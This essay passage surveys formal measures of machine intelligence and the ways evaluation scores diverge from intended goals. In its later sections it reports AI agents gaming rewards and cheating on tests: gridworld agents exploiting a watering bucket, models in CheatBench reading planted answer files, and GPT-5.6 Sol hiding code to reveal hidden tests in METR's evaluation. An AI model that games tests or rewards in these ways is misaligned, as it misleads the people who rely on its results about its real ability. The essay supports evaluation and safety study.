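An agent also scores better in this game if it knows when to stop thinking. Suppose the hash has 100 equally likely inputs, and a robot can test 40 of them before it gets too hot. If it tests up to 40 and takes *P* if none of them works, it can expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 prizes. If it keeps testing until it gets too hot, it can expect 4, and if it takes *P* immediately, it gets 1. An ordinary environment could represent this choice if each test were an action, but the tests take place inside the robot's processor, between one action and the next.

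Genewein and colleagues suggest that universal intelligence is a continuous score that in principle improves with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. That is plausible for Υ, which does not penalize an agent for its computation, but in the Heating Up game extra computation can make an agent lose every prize.

### The naturalized interaction problem

In Soares's naturalized interaction problem, an agent must learn about and act on the world that contains it to achieve some set of goals. A measure based on this problem would replace the one based on Hutter's interaction problem. Soares does not provide such a measure, but he sets out questions that anyone defining one would have to answer.

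One question is which worlds to include. Almost no computable world contains any given agent, so scoring the agent in all of them would be strange. An examiner could use only the worlds that do contain it, but Soares reports that researchers have struggled to define what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. Different agents would also face different tests. If thermostats occurred mostly in gentle worlds and planning programs mostly in dangerous ones, a thermostat might score higher just because its worlds were easier. The set should also include the real world, and Soares warns against assuming that present-day physics describes it correctly, since scientists once thought the world was Newtonian.

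The examiner then has to identify the agent in each world. Somebody has to choose which region of atoms counts as the robot, and it is not obvious whether that region should include the robot's battery or a remote computer that stores its memories. The boundary can also change, for example when the robot replaces a part.

It is harder still to say what the agent could have done instead. In Υ, an examiner can feed a different action to the environment and see what happens. But the brute-force robot is a deterministic machine whose program leads to *X*. If we imagine it acting the same until the last moment and then choosing *P*, it still gets nothing, because the box has already destroyed the prizes. If we imagine it with a different program that never started the search, it gets one prize. Soares notes that researchers do not yet understand this kind of reasoning well.

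An examiner can count the prizes a robot won without considering the alternatives, but needs to consider them to judge how well the robot used its opportunities. One prize is the best possible result for a robot whose hardware would overheat before it found *X*, but a poor result for a robot that could have found *X* without overheating.

Finally, the examiner has to score the resulting history, which for most goals requires ontology identification. In an embedded setting, it is also unclear what counts as successful learning. Soares asks whether an agent should get credit for building itself new sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict.

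The theory of ideal agents would have to change too. AIXI can consider every computable environment because it is larger than all of them, but an embedded agent is smaller than its world. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs that run for at most *t* steps per turn. Running all of these programs takes the predictor more than *t* steps per turn, so any world that contains it also needs more than *t* steps. The predictor therefore gives its own world a probability of zero.

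### Space-time embedded intelligence

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring proposed what they describe as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. They begin with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which judges a program by how well it performs on a particular computer. If the program doesn't choose an action in time, the computer uses a default action.

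Orseau and Ring then move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines what that program will be. An environment that can read an agent's program can also base rewards on that program. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1.

In the final version, the environment runs the program as well, so the formula no longer needs separate symbols for actions and observations. It describes a sequence of states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, of which the designers choose only the first:

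$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here ρ gives the probability of the next state given the earlier ones, *u* is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight of step *t*. The initial program can be at most *l̃* bits long, which Orseau and Ring interpret as the most that programmers are prepared to write. A time limit is unnecessary because the environment determines how much the agent can compute.

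This formula can represent the Heating Up game. The robots start as different programs, and ρ includes the heat that each one produces when it runs. The formula also avoids the question of what a robot could have done instead, because it compares what happens to different initial programs. Orseau and Ring say that only the process that writes the initial program, such as a team of programmers, has a genuine choice.

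One of their examples takes place in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule based on their neighbours. The agent begins as a patch of cells containing a critical pattern called its "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react intelligently to protect it.

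Suppose utility is counted over ten steps, and an agent scores 1/10 for each step it survives. A stationary agent survives all ten steps if no glider comes, but only three if one does. Another agent keeps moving and always survives nine, so its value is 0.9. If *p* is the probability that no glider comes, the stationary agent's value is *p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is higher than 0.9 when *p* is above about 0.86. The ranking therefore depends on the probability of a glider under ρ.

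Soares objects that Orseau and Ring's formula requires a ρ that already describes our beliefs about the environment, so it "sheds little light" on how an embedded agent could learn about its world. Orseau and Ring themselves write that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". Υ also depends on a distribution, but Legg and Hutter specify theirs, apart from the choice of reference machine. Orseau and Ring suggest using a similar universal distribution, biased by what we know about the real world. This ρ would have to rely heavily on that knowledge. A string of bits that works as a program under one world's physics is meaningless under another's, so an unbiased ρ would include many worlds where the agent never runs.

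Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. It ranks programs without explaining how a good one would reason. Orseau and Ring see this as an advantage in handling self-reference, since the best program will deal with it as far as is useful. But anyone designing such a program has to deal with self-reference directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work in which Soares and Benja Fallenstein study an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In a model based on formal logic, one naive approach lets the agent put off an important task forever, roughly because each version can leave it to the next.

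### Environments that respond to the agent's program

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to Legg and Hutter. They keep the two channels but define an extended environment, which takes the agent π as an additional input. The environment can then simulate the agent, so rewards can depend on what the agent *would* do in other circumstances. Their measure, Υ<sub>ext</sub>, uses the same formula as Υ but sums over computable extended environments whose total reward always lies between −1 and 1.

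In one example from Alexander and colleagues, an agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. Pushing a button gives a reward of 1 and ignoring it gives −1. In a room without a button, the environment simulates the agent to find out whether it would have pushed one, and gives −1 if so and 1 if not. Pushing every button therefore averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, while never pushing averages 0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and their average rewards were between −0.24 and −0.50. Each push appears only to add reward, and nothing in the other rooms shows that the penalties depend on whether the agent would push a button.

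Υ<sub>ext</sub> can also give different scores to agents that never behave differently. Suppose one agent always goes left. Another also goes left, but would go right if it had just gone right. That never happens, so both agents go left forever and have the same Υ. An extended environment can simulate what each agent would do after going right, and reward only the first agent.

An evaluator at the hospital could use such a simulation to run a copy of the nursing robot in a ward where nobody is watching, and lower the real robot's reward if the copy puts up a photograph of a smile. The score would then depend on what the robot would do in other situations as well as what it actually does, but someone would still have to think of testing for photographs.

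A high Υ<sub>ext</sub> may not require much self-knowledge. Alexander and colleagues describe a modification called a reality check, which makes an agent repeat its first action from then on if its history includes an action it would not have taken. This does not change the agent's behavior in an ordinary environment, so Υ stays the same. In an experiment that combined a pole-balancing task with two extended environments, the reality check clearly improved the performance of two standard algorithms. Alexander and colleagues consider checking one's own history self-reflective, but they attribute the improvement to the simulated agent becoming trivially predictable, which is a modest kind of self-reflection.

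The formal definition still cannot capture the Heating Up game, because it requires an environment to respond in the same way to every program that computes the same agent. The environment must therefore treat the brute-force robot and the efficient one alike. It also simulates only a copy of the agent, and cannot damage or alter the agent itself.

### AIXI as part of what it predicts

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to make AIXI treat itself as part of the world. Ordinary AIXI predicts perceptions and treats its actions as coming from outside. *Joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff's universal distribution ξ<sub>*U*</sub> to the whole history, including its own actions, and bases its predictions of the next perception on that:

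$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t) := \xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t)$$

Here *h*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the history before step *t*, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the action and *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is the perception that follows, including the reward. Joint AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected reward according to ξ<sup>*U*</sup>.

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its perceptions. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every reward correctly but gives each action a probability of 1/2, while another predicts every action correctly but gives the correct reward a probability of only 0.6. After ten steps, the first has assigned the history a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the second 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. If they started with equal weights, joint AIXI now gives the second about six times as much weight, even though it is worse at predicting reward.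 Ordinary AIXI would give far more weight to the first. If the actions follow a computable rule, the full set of hypotheses also includes one that predicts both actions and rewards correctly, and it will eventually outweigh these two.

According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers had usually assumed without proof that joint AIXI would fail. They prove a failure in a very simple environment, where the reward is the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that ξ<sup>*U*</sup> assigns to the whole reward sequence tends to zero, whereas under ordinary AIXI's beliefs, that probability stays above a fixed positive number. But no program can generate such a sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, because joint AIXI's policy is not among the hypotheses it considers. They do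 not know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well if it chose its own actions.

They also prove that if the agent rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment in which the interaction continues forever, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also holds for environments that involve chance remains an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier proposal by researchers at MIRI. It extends AIXI's hypotheses to programs that can consult a special oracle, which makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter still call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation. An agent that computes without limit would not show how to play the Heating Up game.

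*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper from Google that Hutter co-wrote, builds on this approach. Its agents form beliefs about "universes" that include both themselves and their environment. Each agent's own policy must be among those it considers possible, a condition that joint AIXI fails. An agent can then treat its own actions as evidence about similar agents. Suppose it plays against an exact copy of itself in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3 and mutual defection gives each a reward of 1. Because it expects its copy to make the same choice, it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The theory still assumes that agents maximise reward, and its stated requirements leave out cases where the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy.

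### Embedding and the choice of goals

The delusion box showed that an agent can tamper with its sensors even when its program is outside the environment. When the program is embedded in the environment, the agent itself can also be changed. If the nursing robot records its rewards on a memory chip, the robot or a technician with access to the chip could overwrite the record. An embedded measure could represent both events, but whether they count as success depends on the goal.

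In Orseau and Ring's formula, *u* defines the goal. If *u* is the number on the chip, the best initial program will set that number to the maximum and then protect it, but overwriting the chip gains the robot nothing if *u* counts real smiles in the ward. The formula allows *u* to refer to things outside the robot because Orseau and Ring let the later states π<sub>*t*</sub> cover the whole environment. For example, *u* could also be the number of live cells in the Game of Life. This meets Soares's demand that a measure evaluate outcomes, provided that someone supplies a suitable *u* and can identify the patients in the model.

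An embedded measure need not involve an external goal at all. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, describe an agent as a small automaton simulated by a much larger world, for which the Game of Life is again an example. They propose measuring its *interactivity*, which is how much its past helps to predict its future behaviour:

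$$\mathbb{I}_T := K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

Here *b* is the record of the agent's inputs and outputs, and *T* is the number of future steps. If the future record takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and 200 bits given the past, the agent's interactivity is 800 bits. Interactivity is almost zero for an agent that repeats one action forever, because its future takes few bits to describe even without the past, and for an agent that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

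Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's finite capacity limits its interactivity, a constraint on embedded agents that Υ ignores. They tested an approximate version of the measure on agents that observed only their own actions. The successful agents produced a slowly changing wave and achieved nothing else. The researchers speculate that an agent which can sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour that requires no more than that level, including behaviour that maximises reward. If so, high interactivity would be evidence of ability. But it might not show what the agent achieves, because a robot that cheers up patients could have the same interactivity as one that keeps a photograph in front of a camera.

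## Estimating a score in practice and checking it against the intended task

No computer can calculate Υ exactly, so researchers can only estimate a real agent's score by running the agent in a sample of environments. Shane Legg and Joel Veness developed a way to do this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called the resulting score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

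### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness avoid having to calculate Kolmogorov complexity by writing programs at random, in effect tossing a coin for each bit. A given program of ℓ bits then turns up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so short programs appear more often and the sampling itself supplies the weights. The estimate is a plain average over *N* programs:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) := \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

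Here *V̂* is the reward that agent π collects in a single trial with program *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. Every program that computes an environment adds to its weight, and the shortest adds the most. This saves a great deal of work because researchers don't have to compute each environment's complexity. For the letter-series C-test, they had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

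Legg and Veness chose BF as their reference machine. BF is a programming language with eight instructions that move a pointer along a row of cells, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. In each cycle, the environment program receives the agent's recent actions as input. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that some environments would involve chance.

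The test differs from Υ in several ways. There is no general way to tell whether a program will stop, so Legg and Veness allow 1,000 steps per cycle and discard any program that needs more. They also discard programs with no instruction to read the agent's actions or none to write output. Since they cannot check whether a program respects Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, they give every trial a fixed number of cycles and weight the reward in each cycle equally. They do not discount later rewards because that would give the least weight to late cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

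The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign. An agent that acts at random therefore has an AIQ of 0, a baseline that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had suggested.

Sampling error can hide a difference between two agents. If single trials have a standard deviation of 50 points, the 95% margin of error for an agent's average score is about 10 points after 100 trials and about 1 point after 10,000. Legg and Veness address this partly by running both agents on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample. If the agents' results have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between them falls from 5,000 to 500, and a tenth as many trials give the same precision.

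They compared six agents, all but the most expensive on 10,000 samples per test. With 100,000 cycles per trial, the scores rose in this order:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns a value for each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, and passes credit back to earlier actions |
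| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model and simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score, but letting it learn from a longer history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8. Changing the number of symbols on the tape, or swapping the reward and the observation, made little difference to the overall pattern.

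In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Ondřej Vadinský repeated Legg and Veness's experiments. His results agreed well with theirs for the simpler learning agents but not for MC-AIXI. He also found that the number of available actions mattered more than they had reported.

The sensible ordering is some evidence that Hibbard's rigged reference machines are not typical. Legg and Veness call it a single data point, but find some hope in BF being the first machine they tried. However, they judged the ordering against their own expectations, which works only for agents whose relative ability is already fairly clear. The test also depends heavily on short programs. Almost 40% of the programs in their environment distribution had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five did nothing very interesting. As in Υ, the rewards in these random programs need not represent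 an outcome anyone intended.

### The anytime test and a comparison with people

AIQ gives every agent the same mixture of environments, so a capable agent spends much of the test on trivial ones and a weak agent faces many it cannot learn. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead designed a test that adapts to the agent. They call it an anytime test because an examiner can stop it at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

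In a simplified version, the agent moves up one level of complexity after earning a positive reward and down one level after earning a negative one. An agent that can handle environments up to level 6 would soon move between levels 6 and 7, where further trials are most informative. Complex environments also count for more than they do in Υ.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to test people, animals and machines of any speed, so they had to decide whether to count time. An agent that takes a second over each action and one that takes an hour may get the same score per action, but their scores per hour will differ. They define four tests, two of which take time into account, with an anytime version of each. An examiner can also restrict the environments to measure a narrower skill. For example, if actions affect rewards but not observations, the test measures prediction without planning.

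An adaptive test needs its environments ordered correctly by difficulty. If an environment is complicated but offers an easy way to earn reward, an agent can move up a level without showing more ability. Hernández-Orallo later defined difficulty by the length of the shortest policy that passes, which avoids this problem but is much harder to calculate.

In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Javier Insa-Cabrera and co-workers, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gave tests based on this approach to people and a Q-learning program. Q-learning keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed path. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than the program. They suspect that the environments had a simple random structure,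 which suits an algorithm better than a person.

Psychologists often check a new test by giving it to groups that are known to differ. A test of general intelligence should give adults much higher scores than a small table of numbers, because adults can also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a trade. This test did not, most likely because it measured how quickly an agent learns small arbitrary patterns and left out most of what people use their intelligence for.

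The result does not refute Υ, because Insa-Cabrera and co-workers used a small family of environments rather than a sample of all programs. It does raise a doubt about AIQ, because people might do badly on that test too. Legg and Veness compared only artificial agents, and they found many of the 30-symbol programs incomprehensible when they read the code. Legg and Hutter had suspected that a human's Υ might not be far above that of some learning algorithms. If so, either people are less intelligent than they seem or Υ measures something narrower than the word "intelligence" suggests, and we could not tell which from a low human score.

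### A second score that the agent never sees

Someone who designs an environment for a purpose can record, separately from the reward, whether the agent achieves that purpose. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this in eight small grid environments from DeepMind. Each has a reward that the agent learns from and a performance score that only the evaluator sees.

In one environment, the agent waters tomatoes and receives reward at each step for every plant that looks watered. If it steps onto a tile with a bucket, all the plants look watered, whatever their real condition. The performance score counts only plants that really are watered. Suppose there are ten plants and a trial lasts 100 steps. An agent that ignores the bucket and keeps an average of eight plants watered gets 800 for both reward and performance. An agent that goes straight to the bucket gets a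 reward of about 1,000, but if the plants dry out after ten steps, its performance is about 100.

In another environment, a supervisor penalises the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut, but is absent in some episodes. The performance score subtracts the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the environments satisfactorily. Where the reward and the performance score differed, the agents generally learned to collect reward at the expense of performance.

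In some other environments, the reward and the performance score are identical. In one, an agent learns to walk around a pool of lava and then faces a pool with a slightly different shape. If it falls in, the reward was correct but the agent failed to cope with the change. Comparing the reward with the performance score therefore helps an evaluator distinguish a competent agent with a misleading reward from an agent that lacks the skill.

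The evaluator uses the hidden score to judge whether an agent and its reward together produce the intended behavior. This is fair even though the agent cannot see the score and, as Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem implies, may be unable to infer it. Like any evaluator's score, it stops working as a check once developers train or select agents on it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used the same kind of check in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to test whether the gap widens as agents become more capable. They tried nine flawed proxy rewards in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control over their actions or more accurate observations.

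In a traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to help cars merge onto the highway. Larger ones learned to stop a car on the slip road, which kept highway traffic fast but made the cars behind it wait. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly after a small increase in capability. The other four proxies showed no such decline. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a systematic demonstration that stronger optimisation can raise a proxy while harming the intended objective.

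Both studies used small agents trained for one task. *CheatBench*, from the Center for AI Safety, applies a similar idea to current language-model agents. Each environment makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but also contains a clue to a way of cheating. In one, the agent has to work out from visual details where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata point to a file containing the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, though noticing the metadata does not. An evaluator who looked only at the submitted coordinates would give full marks to an agent that copied them from the file.

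The nine agents' overall cheating rates across ten categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next command. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer models did and used fewer of those they found.

This agrees with Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's finding, but capability is not the only influence. Outside the flattery category, which Phan and colleagues score differently, Claude Opus 5 cheated in about 49% of cases and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 11%. A more capable agent can find more ways to cheat, but whether it uses them seems to depend on how its developers trained it.

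These rates also depend on the test conditions. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's own harness, the software that lets a model use tools, and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. A low rate means only that an agent passed up the opportunities the researchers planted. CheatBench also counts failed attempts, so its rates measure how often an agent tries to cheat, not how much cheating inflates its score.

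### One model, three time horizons

An evaluation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how much cheating can affect a model's headline score. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can run for two hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). To calculate the horizon, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

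In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
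|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as METR's original trend suggested, the choice of rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

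For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and passes the other four by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same attempts therefore put the model's 50% horizon below, at or above 16 hours, depending on how the evaluator treats cheating.

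Someone who wants usable work should count cheating as failure, since a program that passes by reading the hidden tests may be worthless. But this can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it tried. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing mark, much as Υ measures reward regardless of how the agent obtained it. Breaking into a test in ten minutes takes skill, but it doesn't show that the model could do a job that takes a person two weeks. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves mostly easier ones if the model cheats mainly when honest work is difficult. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

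All three treatments depend on the evaluator detecting the cheating, because undetected cheating is counted as honest success. METR relied partly on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI, when it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

The tasks and testing software also affect horizons. When METR changed them in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times on which the measure depends. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although some tasks have few attempts and others have no successful ones. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, which gives a range of about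 5 to 26 hours for an estimate of 11.3 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. People score work more slowly than automatic tests do, but a design that only passed automatic checks would not have satisfied these judges.

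Estimates from actual work are also lower than the time horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026, agents at the company succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them. The work estimates and the time horizons are not directly comparable, since the tasks and the agents differ. OpenAI's average also combines very different success rates, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. At those rates, a team that divided its tasks equally between these two would have a success rate of 52%, and a team with nine coding tasks for every monitoring task would have a rate of about 30%.

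### Tests that reject correct work

A scoring rule can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires a function name that the description never mentions.

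The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because models often failed them, so it is not an estimate for the whole set. But even if every other problem were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but failed the tests for those 82 would score 83.6%. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that reproduces the original fix from training may use the unmentioned name and pass where an equally good programmer fails.

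Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected work can affect the same score. Let *q* be the share of tasks an agent really solves, β the share of its correct solutions that the test rejects, and α the share of its unsuccessful attempts that the test accepts. The reported pass rate is

$$s = q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\,\alpha$$

Suppose the test rejects 20% of correct solutions. An agent that solves 70% of tasks and never gets an incorrect solution past the test has a pass rate of 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Another agent solves only 50% of tasks but gets an incorrect solution past the test in half of its other attempts, so its pass rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. The second agent ranks higher even though it solves fewer tasks.

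An evaluator can find the real figure by checking both passes and failures by hand. In 100 attempts, the second agent has 65 passes, of which 40 are genuine, and 35 failures, of which 10 were correct solutions, so it solved 50 tasks. Correcting only the passes would give 40, and correcting only the failures would give 75.

### Why these cases do not test Υ

CheatBench, METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified are finite sets of tasks that people chose, mostly from computer work, so a model's results on them are a poor guide to its Υ. Υ also differs from these benchmarks because the agent receives its reward during the interaction and can learn from it, while a model that takes a coding test may never find out whether it passed.

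As with the photograph in the simulated ward, extracting hidden answers is cheating only relative to a purpose that is not part of the environment. These cases therefore support Soares's objection to treating such a score as a measure of goal achievement, but they do not show that Υ is wrong as a definition, since it may still measure what its formula describes.

Anyone judging a reported score, whether it comes from random programs or real work, can make a few checks:

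- Find out exactly what event raises the score, and whether an agent could cause that event without doing the task.
- Look for a separate measurement of the intended outcome, which the agent could not influence and the developers did not use for training.
- See how the result changes when the evaluator counts rule-breaking attempts as failures, discards them or counts them as successes.
- Check whether anyone has examined a sample of failures as well as passes.
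- See whether the ranking survives a different set of tasks, a longer trial or another harness.
- Compare the difference between two agents with the margin of error, including any error in the estimated difficulty of the tasks.
- Look for scores from a random agent, a very simple program and people. If people score no higher than the simple program, the test probably measures something narrower than general intelligence.
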